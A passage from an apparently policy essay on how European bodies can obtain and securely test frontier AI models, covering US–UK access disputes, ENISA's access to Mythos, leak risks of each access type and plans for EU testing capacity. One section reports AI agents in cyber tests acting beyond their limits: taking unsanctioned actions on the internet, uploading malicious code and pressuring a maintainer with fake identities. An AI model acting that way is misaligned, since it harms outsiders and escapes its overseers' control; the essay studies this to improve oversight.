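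These people were all anonymous, but they included officials of both governments, so the White House very probably did make a request. Its date and exact wording are not public, so it is hard to say whether it caused the Mythos 5.1 decision three weeks before the report. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to be following the request.

Accounts also differ on how firm the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies, while Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that it "ordered" them. The difference may not have mattered much to a company that had seen the government block exports in June. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful. In March, the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let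 US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware.

The senior official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release weeks earlier. The Americans may have already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy may have been newer or less strict than the official suggested.

If US testers simply go first, British testers could still test models before release but would have less time. The June executive order lets the US government have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it. British testers might then have a week before the public launch. They could still complete some runs, since GPT-6 Astra's median time in Zero Energy was under two days. But they would have little time to investigate a strange result, and the developer would have even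 less to fix any problems they found.

### The October reversal

According to Butcher, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, publicly confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express.

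Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The example therefore doesn't show that the institute had regained access to the models it had reportedly lost, and Narayan did not list the other models it was testing. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan spoke of working with the Americans to "retain" access.

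The Zero Energy report of 1 December is better evidence about OpenAI, because the company has said the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The evidence about Anthropic is still The Telegraph's report and Narayan's general assurance.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. If the same policy also kept Mythos 5.1 from the British, they had no access to Anthropic's newest models for about six weeks. Even 17 days is long given how often new models are released. ITPro lists three that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September alone: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear whether UK AISI had seen any of them before launch.

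Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement with Washington would last. He said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" because it depends on technology from abroad. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models, but he did not say the same about the generation after it. Neither government appears to have published any terms for the arrangement.

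### How stable is CAISI?

CAISI is less likely than UK AISI to lose access to American models, since the White House wants American tests to come first. CAISI's own future is harder to predict. It began under a 2023 executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, but the centre survived with a new name and a new mission, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Tom's Hardware reported that by May 2026, members of Congress had drafted bills to give the centre permanent legal standing, but none had passed. A commerce secretary can therefore change its purpose without a vote in Congress.

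The White House can also change CAISI's leadership quickly. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become director, but was out after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Chris Fall replaced him. The episode may make it harder for CAISI to hire from the leading laboratories, which is how UK AISI built much of its expertise.

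The centre's agreements with developers have been more stable than its leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the Trump administration's priorities, so the terms evidently depend on who is president. But both companies stayed, even though Anthropic was in open conflict with another part of the government. A European regulator can reasonably expect CAISI to keep testing American models, but can be much less certain about what it will test for and who will see the results.

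In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to an unnamed White House official. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to manage the centre for about six months, according to an unnamed Commerce Department official.

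Cairncross's role makes it risky for Europeans to count on CAISI as a backup for UK AISI. His office reportedly asked for models to be kept from the British, and he was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If the White House became more restrictive, the AI Office could lose British and American results at the same time.

CAISI may also change again in early 2027. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI, including on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump announced the group in early October, so its recommendations should arrive around the start of February. The group could recommend strengthening CAISI or giving its work to another body.

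### What the midterms have changed so far

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new members take their seats in January, but the president will still control the agencies that test models and restrict exports. For now, the result has mostly changed expectations in Brussels. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject but would take time.

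Congress could write CAISI into law, increase its small budget and require it to publish its findings. A bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. More funding may be easier to get than a new law, because Congress and the president have to agree on spending every year. Committees can also hold hearings without the president's consent, which might reveal more about the secret testing framework.

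None of this would necessarily help the AI Office. A law could secure CAISI's future without giving Europeans any right to see its results. Democrats who want stricter oversight of AI companies may also agree with the White House that American agencies should examine dangerous models before foreigners do.

### A favour or a bargain?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, called the Mythos 5.1 episode "just the start of what is to come". He thinks any British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two years is not serious. In TNW's account of his argument, the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

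The way Britain regained its access supports McBride. Narayan lobbied for it and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Regulators cannot count on such lobbying and summits before every launch. Unrelated disputes could also disrupt access. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". The two governments also increasingly disagree about AI itself. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The compact would include independent checks on developers. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

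The opposite view is that Britain gives the Americans something they need. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, and its budget is about eight times as large. Developers also benefit from the institute's pre-release tests, which have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which suggests that they value good relations with the British government. On this view, the White House wanted to go first and never meant to shut the British out, so access was always likely to return.

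Both views fit the speed of the reversal. But the Americans had just as much to gain from British testing in September, when the White House reportedly asked the companies to hold their models back. Mutual benefit is therefore a better explanation for the return of access than a reason to expect any particular model to reach London on time. It seems most likely that UK AISI will test most American models before release and occasionally miss some for a few weeks. That would be acceptable for the AI Office if it uses British results as warnings, since a late warning is still useful. It would be a much bigger problem if the AI Office had cancelled its own test of a model and then learned at launch that the British had not run theirs.

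The missing models will probably also be the most important ones, because American officials have the strongest reason to delay foreign access when a model is unusually good at breaking into computers. De Zoete told Parliament that his institute tests a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". That selection may be enough for a government that wants to know what AI can do in general. But the AI Office has to judge each provider separately, and it would learn very little about the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 from a test of OpenAI's Astra.

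If Washington cut off access for longer, European testers could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission. UK AISI found that two recent ones matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Testers could then study those abilities, but by then Europeans might have been using the closed model, or defending against attacks that used it, for months.

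## Getting direct access to models and keeping it secure

European bodies can rely less on US and UK government tests by testing models themselves, but they need access to the models first. In 2026, ENISA had OpenAI's newest model within about a week of its release but waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Other organisations were already using both models when ENISA received them, so it did no pre-deployment testing. Access also creates security risks, because a tester can leak a developer's secrets and a model can attack outsiders during a test.

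### How ENISA got its models

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Members could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks and public services use every day. No European institution could see the findings.

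Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the hearing that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. She also warned that other models would soon have similar abilities. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, expected a few painful years but no doomsday, partly because companies were already using weaker models to repair their own software.

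The same month, George Osborne, a former British chancellor leading OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer it a new cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also gave no details of how the Commission would protect a model once it had one.

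At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and scope of access. A source told Pisonero Hernández that the priority was a framework for "secure access" on the European side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The temporary US export restrictions further complicated the talks. The Commission has not said whether its new enforcement powers, or pressure from Parliament, helped produce the agreement.

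On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but not the newer Mythos 5.1 (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*). Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier. ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

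Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards are on. If ENISA joined Glasswing on the same terms as other members, it could search European software for flaws and share its findings with regulators. But Glasswing's defence-only rule may not allow ENISA to try to break Mythos's own safeguards, and the AI Office would need the results of such tests.

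### Did Anthropic and Washington shut Europe out?

The Commission complained in July that people outside Europe increasingly decide who can use the most advanced cyber models. It accepted that security could justify restrictions but said the criteria were usually unclear, according to ABC Color. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive for restricting access to Mythos. Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish cybersecurity company, argues in an article for CEPA that Anthropic may have avoided duties under the AI Act by keeping the model in a closed preview.

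Ilves nevertheless thinks the exclusion was a rational response to Europe's weaknesses. Britain had a testing institute with secure procedures and, since 2024, an agreement with the United States to share evaluation methods and exchange staff. The EU had legal authority, but no body that companies and security agencies would trust with such a sensitive model. The Commission's vague answer in May about safeguards supports her argument.

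But OpenAI offered its cyber model to the same Commission that month, despite the lack of a secure European laboratory. Britain has a secure laboratory and still didn't get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to no organisation outside the United States. Ilves could reply that Anthropic had more to lose, because Mythos may have been more dangerous than the model OpenAI offered. I think European security probably explains part of the delay between June and September, while the two sides negotiated terms. It explains the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 much less well. A secure laboratory would remove one good reason to refuse the EU access, but the American government could still keep a model inside the United States if it wanted to.

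### What each form of access could expose

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how much of a model's inner workings a tester can see. A European regulator also needs to know how much damage a theft, a leak or a dishonest employee could do.

Ordinary remote use is the least risky kind of access. Testers send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. This is enough to check whether a product's safeguards work in Polish, or to measure how persuasive it is. If the model is on public sale, a thief who steals a tester's login gains almost nothing, and the developer can cancel the account. But Mythos was never on public sale, so even an ordinary login would be valuable to a criminal, or to an employee willing to sell one.

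The flaws a regulator finds with a model can be more sensitive than its login to the model. Project Glasswing's members used Mythos to find more than 10,000 critical software flaws in one month, according to Techzine. If ENISA had a similar list for European hospitals and lost it, attackers would know which flaws to exploit until somebody repaired them, and cancelling ENISA's account would not stop them.

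Remote use is more dangerous when the safeguards are removed. Testers need this access for capability tests such as Zero Energy, but anyone who stole it would also get the model's full abilities, and a dishonest tester could use them to plan a cyberattack. The developer can still monitor the account and close it, so the damage depends largely on how quickly someone notices the misuse.

Testers can also ask to see the probabilities behind a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A team that asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each token in that answer can multiply them to find how likely the whole answer is. This works less well for answers the model could word in many ways, such as a recipe. Competitors could also use leaked probabilities to work out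 the model's size and parts of its design.

Some tests also require fine-tuning, or training the model further on the tester's own examples. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. It is particularly useful when customers can also fine-tune the model, because they could bring out the same abilities. If the examples leaked, criminals could copy the method.

Internal documents range from a simple list of safety measures to full test reports, details of the training data and exact filter settings. The AI Office needs them to check a provider's claims, for instance whether a company reported only the results it got with safeguards on. A leaked list of safety measures would do little harm. Leaked filter settings could help attackers get past the safeguards on every customer's version, and full test transcripts may contain information about specific pathogens. Leaked details of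 the training data could let a competitor copy how the company selects it. I consider the most detailed documents riskier to share than remote access because a developer can close an account but cannot recall a leaked document.

Even complete documents may leave out the most important judgements. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle such choices, and that developers should have to disclose them as choices. A tester with full access to Astra could measure how much harder the monitoring had become, but would still have to ask OpenAI why it considered the change acceptable.

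Model weights are the most dangerous thing to leak. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, records or control, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot get the copy back. A dishonest employee who copied the weights would therefore do far more lasting damage than one who misused a login.

Some evaluations examine a model's internal workings, for example to look for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) or for signs that the model is deliberately hiding an ability. Testers need to observe and alter the model's internal calculations, but they don't need their own copy of the weights. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and give testers remote access, or invite them to its offices. Charnock and colleagues warn that such detailed access still makes it easier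 to reconstruct parts of the model. A copy in Europe would let the AI Office test without the developer watching, or study a version the developer had withdrawn, but for most decisions these benefits don't seem worth the risk of holding one.

The AI Office should ask for only as much access as it needs to answer its question. Charnock and colleagues suggest that ordinary prompting and basic information might be enough for a minor update. They propose limited access to the model's internal workings for a large jump in capability, and full access when the decision to release the model depends on the result. Testers also need time. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to the model's output probabilities can partly make up for a short test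 because testers need fewer samples. Documents cannot replace access to the model, since even a full description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor.

### When the model causes the damage

Charnock and colleagues' January 2026 list of security risks is mostly about leaks, theft and misuse by people. That summer, models caused damage during tests without anyone telling them to.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) details the July cyber tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

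The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents.

None of the agents escaped from their closed-off computing environment. The testers had deliberately given them internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. A European laboratory that focused only on preventing escapes could therefore have had the same incident.

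Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions, misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave again, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. It is also unclear when the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, Mythos 5 is the model that ENISA began testing about six weeks later.

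Developers have had similar accidents in their own tests. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and the company found that four models had reached the open internet because testers had misconfigured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, The Next Web reported. A European tester has to guard against both configuration mistakes like these and misjudgements like that of UK AISI, which chose to allow internet access and misjudged the risk.

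UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and new monitoring can flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. Restricting internet access can make an agent seem less capable than it is, because the agent may be unable to download its usual tools. Testers can reduce this problem by copying tools into the test environment beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the agent will try to use.

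### Testing inside the laboratories

Testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights and the most sensitive documents there. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on the evaluation.

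Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The terms of its agreement show how much control a developer can keep. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

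The AI Office would need better terms to base a decision on such work, since judges reviewing the decision would need to see the evidence. It would also have to protect its test questions, because a developer that runs the tests on its own computers could record the questions and train on them. Working on the developer's premises doesn't make the model any safer, as Anthropic's accidents show.

In October, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would join developers during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). The paper also calls for independent evaluators who have already passed security checks, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

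Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that developers' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments must take over these initiatives. He has a point, since a company that invites evaluators can also stop inviting them. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that France and Estonia also supported international work on AI safety at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, but it does not report that either endorsed the Hungarian team.

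The power to stop development would be the hardest part to achieve. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, and the AI Act excludes most research and testing on models not yet on the European market. The EU would probably need new legislation and the cooperation of the American companies and their government. Companies may also be more willing to admit experts who can only report problems than experts who can stop a product. If Hungary gave up this power, the team would have a better chance of getting in, and the AI Office could still use its existing powers once the model reached Europe.

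### Secure rooms, cleared staff and encrypted tests

CEPA's article calls for a secure European facility and a restricted procedure for testing models with strategic cyber abilities, without broad public disclosure. If the weights stayed on the developer's servers, the facility would mainly protect logins, documents and findings. Other industries already use suitable precautions, such as temporary accounts that close automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, supervised rooms for reading the most sensitive documents, and logs of every file opened.

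Such records help investigators after a leak but don't necessarily prevent one. Dividing sensitive tasks among several people makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone, but it requires more staff, and ENISA is a small agency.

Security clearance reduces the risk of hiring a spy or a thief. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as giving a dangerous agent too much internet access. EU countries vet their own citizens, so an American developer might have to trust several national vetting systems. Cleared staff can also unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. This risk is particularly high at the AI Office because it supervises competing developers.

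Some technical methods would let testers and developers work together without fully trusting each other. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer could load its encrypted model and the AI Office its encrypted questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The developer would keep its weights secret and could not train on the questions. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a result came from the checkpoint sold in Europe.

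Charnock and colleagues think these methods still need to become more efficient and easier to use before testers can rely on them at scale. Current secure enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time. If the enclave releases only a score, the AI Office cannot check whether the model cheated, so it would also need to negotiate access to the logs. An enclave also does not stop an agent from attacking somebody if the testers connect the agent to the internet.

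## The case for European testing capacity and what is being built

European officials who obtain a frontier model still need people who know how to test it. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the European Commission wants Europe to have a working evaluation capacity in 2027. The best argument for this capacity is that the AI Office needs its own testers to use the powers the AI Act already gives it. Supporters also often appeal to "technological sovereignty", meaning Europe's ability to act without depending on foreign technology or permission.

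### Checking what companies claim

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the AI Office should test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked for broader checks in an open letter to the European Council. They argued, in Uuk's summary, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power a company used. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, so a company that understated its figure might escape the strictest rules.

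The summer's accidents illustrate how hard some claims are to check. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The AI Office can ask how Anthropic searched its records, but it needs people who have run similar tests to judge whether the search could have missed something.

Even good testers need to know which decisions a company made about safety and testing. Martino Lena points out that developers partly define for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of such decisions, which would make companies' choices visible without prescribing them. The AI Office could then see, for example, that two developers who reported similar results had stopped testing at very different points.

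One objection to building European testing capacity is that testers would still need access to American models. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, said in April that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Even an excellent laboratory in Brussels could not have tested Mythos that month. The objection is strong for unreleased models but much weaker once a model is on sale, because the AI Office can then request access under Article 92 and may instead lack people to do the testing. In the meantime, European testers could practise on open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission.

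### When an ally withholds or delays its findings

Some member states share the Commission's dislike of foreign control over frontier models. Finland and Estonia told EU leaders in November that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană. At a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that some parts of the world consider AI safety their own business and that she disagrees, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

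An ally could have good reasons to delay sharing its findings. Suppose British testers discover that an unreleased model can break into software used by hospitals across Europe. The British government might want to fix the software in its own hospitals before telling anyone abroad, since everyone who knows about the flaw could leak it. A European team could find the flaw itself and warn European hospitals sooner, but only if it had access to the model.

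Critics of European sovereignty policies worry instead that Europe could lose access to American technology. Simon Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, argues that small differences between models matter a great deal when one side attacks a network and the other defends it. He says Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs fourteen times as much. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, makes a similar argument about cloud computing in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*. It expects rules that exclude foreign providers to hurt European users more than the providers.

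These are good arguments against making Europeans use European products, but a testing laboratory does not keep anyone's products out. ICLE itself wants Europe to build more capacity, and Grimm supports government AI institutes because he thinks they can win access to American models. The risk would arise if the EU barred companies from selling a model until European testers had examined it. A developer might then decide not to release the model in Europe, and European hospitals would lose a tool for finding flaws that attackers elsewhere could still exploit.

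Being based in Europe would not make a laboratory fully independent either. ICLE cites OVH, a cloud company headquartered in the EU, which received a Canadian order to hand over data it held in the EU. A European laboratory holding an American developer's documents might face similar demands from American courts, or be bound by a contract that limits what it can publish.

### Understanding other people's tests

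The Decoder argued that Europe's real problem with Mythos was the lack of an institution working at UK AISI's technical level. The AI Office would need this expertise even if it received every British test result, because people learn to notice the effects of token limits and scoring rules mainly by running tests themselves.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already cites UK AISI's estimate of how fast models' cyber abilities are growing, in a footnote on its first page. Citing a foreign result as a warning is reasonable. But if the Commission wanted to base a decision about one company on the same research, somebody in Brussels would have to know how much the estimate depended on the testers' computing budget.

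Officials also need to use current models. Grimm heard in private conversations that Commission staff were still using GPT-4o in late 2025, when much better models were available, and that they had to use outdated open models for private material. He thinks staff who know only weak models will find it hard to take the risks of strong ones seriously. His evidence is anecdotal and may not describe the AI Office's own technical staff. If it does, giving them current models would cost much less than building a laboratory.

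The main objection to spending more on testing is that Europe needs the money for other things. On 18 November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, asked for a large AI budget in the EU's 2028–2034 spending plan. They warned that anything not secured in the current negotiations would not exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Their five priorities include investment, talent and less red tape, but not testing. At the December meeting, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, also stressed that Europe needs to catch up in developing advanced models, according to UA.News.

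But testing costs far less than computing. The EU is planning a €30 billion project for seven AI computing centres, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). UK AISI's £360 million in public funding is less than 2% of that. Hiring is harder than funding, because specialists who could test models for the AI Office could earn far more building them.

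Europe could avoid some of this competition by working with foreign testers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The AI Office could, for instance, send staff to work at UK AISI for a year. But they would need a team to return to, and UK AISI would have more reason to train them if that team could later share the work.

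### Influence in negotiations

Technical credibility requires real research, which gives Europe more influence over global standards, according to CFG, a Brussels think tank. Governments are already discussing such standards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The November open letter calls on the EU to support Canada's proposed "Technology Stability Board" for AI.

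If governments create an international body, countries with experienced testers will probably write most of its methods. In the joint exercise of July 2025, for example, the teams used American code for one of the cyber benchmarks. A European delegation asking for safeguard tests in Polish or Maltese would be more persuasive if it brought a working test and some results.

Finland and Estonia want the EU to invest in European frontier models, which they call the foundation of Europe's influence over the future of AI. A country with its own frontier developer can offer more in negotiations than one with only a testing laboratory. But the Commission estimates that building such models would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. A good testing team would be useful long before the first model was ready.

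Skilled testers can influence how governments test a model, but their skill doesn't let them decide who receives it. UK AISI is probably the best government tester in the world, yet Anthropic didn't give it Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Does the European market give the EU more leverage?

The EU has a market of about 450 million people, much larger than Britain's. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model there, and a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before selling one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed the Code of Practice, which suggests they care about their position in Europe.

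This leverage is weakest with models that a company keeps off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. The Commission's guidelines may narrow this gap a little. According to The Decoder, they count a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. If a developer used an unreleased model to run customer accounts in Europe, the AI Office might be able to ask about it. The office probably couldn't ask about a model that the developer had only shown to a few American security teams.

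Market power also does little against open-weight models. According to CEPS, Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but people could still download the model's weights. CEPS proposes putting legal duties on the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. This would probably stop most companies from using a banned model by accident, but it would do much less to stop criminals, who can copy the weights from one another.

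Even with an ordinary commercial model, the EU would hurt its own citizens if it carried out its threat of a ban. Banning a popular coding model would disrupt thousands of European companies, and the developer would know that the Commission wanted to avoid this. European governments have even less power as customers. Grimm calculates that if three large governments together spent $3 billion a year on AI models, that would be about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

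The US government can also block a deal in which a developer gives Europeans access to a model in return for permission to sell it. It can do this by forbidding the model's export, as it did with two Anthropic models in June.

The EU's leverage is therefore greatest when a developer has released a model in Europe, or badly wants to, and the American government doesn't object. Even then, the AI Office needs good testers, because it must run its own evaluation before it can use Article 93 to ask for better safeguards. A company has less reason to fear that request if it knows the Office can't run a convincing evaluation. But market power and good testers together might still not have brought Mythos 5.1 to Europe in September.

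### Who can test in Europe today

The AI Office, which had 145 staff by July 2026, has had trouble hiring. In autumn 2025 it still had key leadership posts to fill. The Decoder reported that rigid pay rules left it little room to attract people from private companies, and that recruitment took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs. Grimm adds that the Commission tries to balance the nationalities of its staff, which can make it harder to hire the best specialist. UK AISI can pay more than the British government usually does and can employ foreigners.

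The AI Office can get around some of these problems by hiring outside organisations. In November, it chose the consulting company Capgemini to lead a group that will help it assess cyber risks, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The other members are the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. The group will study new kinds of AI-assisted attack, build evaluation tools and test models when the Office asks. The Office could therefore have cyber testers before the new European capacity opens.

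Consultancies also earn money by helping clients install AI products, so the Office should check whether any member of the group depends on a developer whose models the group tests. The Office also needs staff who can recognize a poor evaluation, because without them it would depend on a contractor instead of the UK.

Several EU countries have their own institutions. France created INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It brings together existing public bodies, including the laboratory LNE, which therefore contributes to both the French and the European work. Spain has AESIA, which supervises how organisations use AI.

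Germany had a cybersecurity agency, the BSI, but no AI testing institute when Anthropic announced Mythos. Politico asked eight national cyber agencies in Europe about the model, and only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Anthropic had explained to the BSI how Mythos worked but had not let it test the model. On 8 June, Germany's National Security Council announced that it would create an AI Security Institute. Grimm suggests a special law to let the institute hire and spend more freely, like the one Germany passed for its innovation agency, SPRIND.

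National institutes could give the EU more testers and some protection if one team lost access to a model. They could also compete for the same few specialists and ask developers for the same tests. Since only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, it would make sense for the Office to agree with France and Germany on how to divide the work before the German institute starts hiring.

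National governments have been slow with simpler tasks. They had until August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act in each country. By November 2026, ten had made only a preliminary decision, and Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen any, according to mitk.am. These authorities will mostly supervise finished products, so the delay has little direct effect on frontier testing. But it makes ambitious national promises harder to believe, including those of Hungary, which wants to send EU experts into AI developers' laboratories.

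### The July 2026 Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on 7 July. Three of the plan's measures involve testing or access to models, but only one, the evaluation capacity, would help the AI Office check whether a provider complies with the AI Act.

| Measure | Main purpose | Helps check compliance? | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Test models and their safeguards for systemic risks | Yes | 2027 |
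| Access blueprint | Help European organisations get restricted cyber models | No | End of 2026 |
| ENISA–Joint Research Centre platform | Try out AI as a tool for cyber defence | No | End of 2026 |

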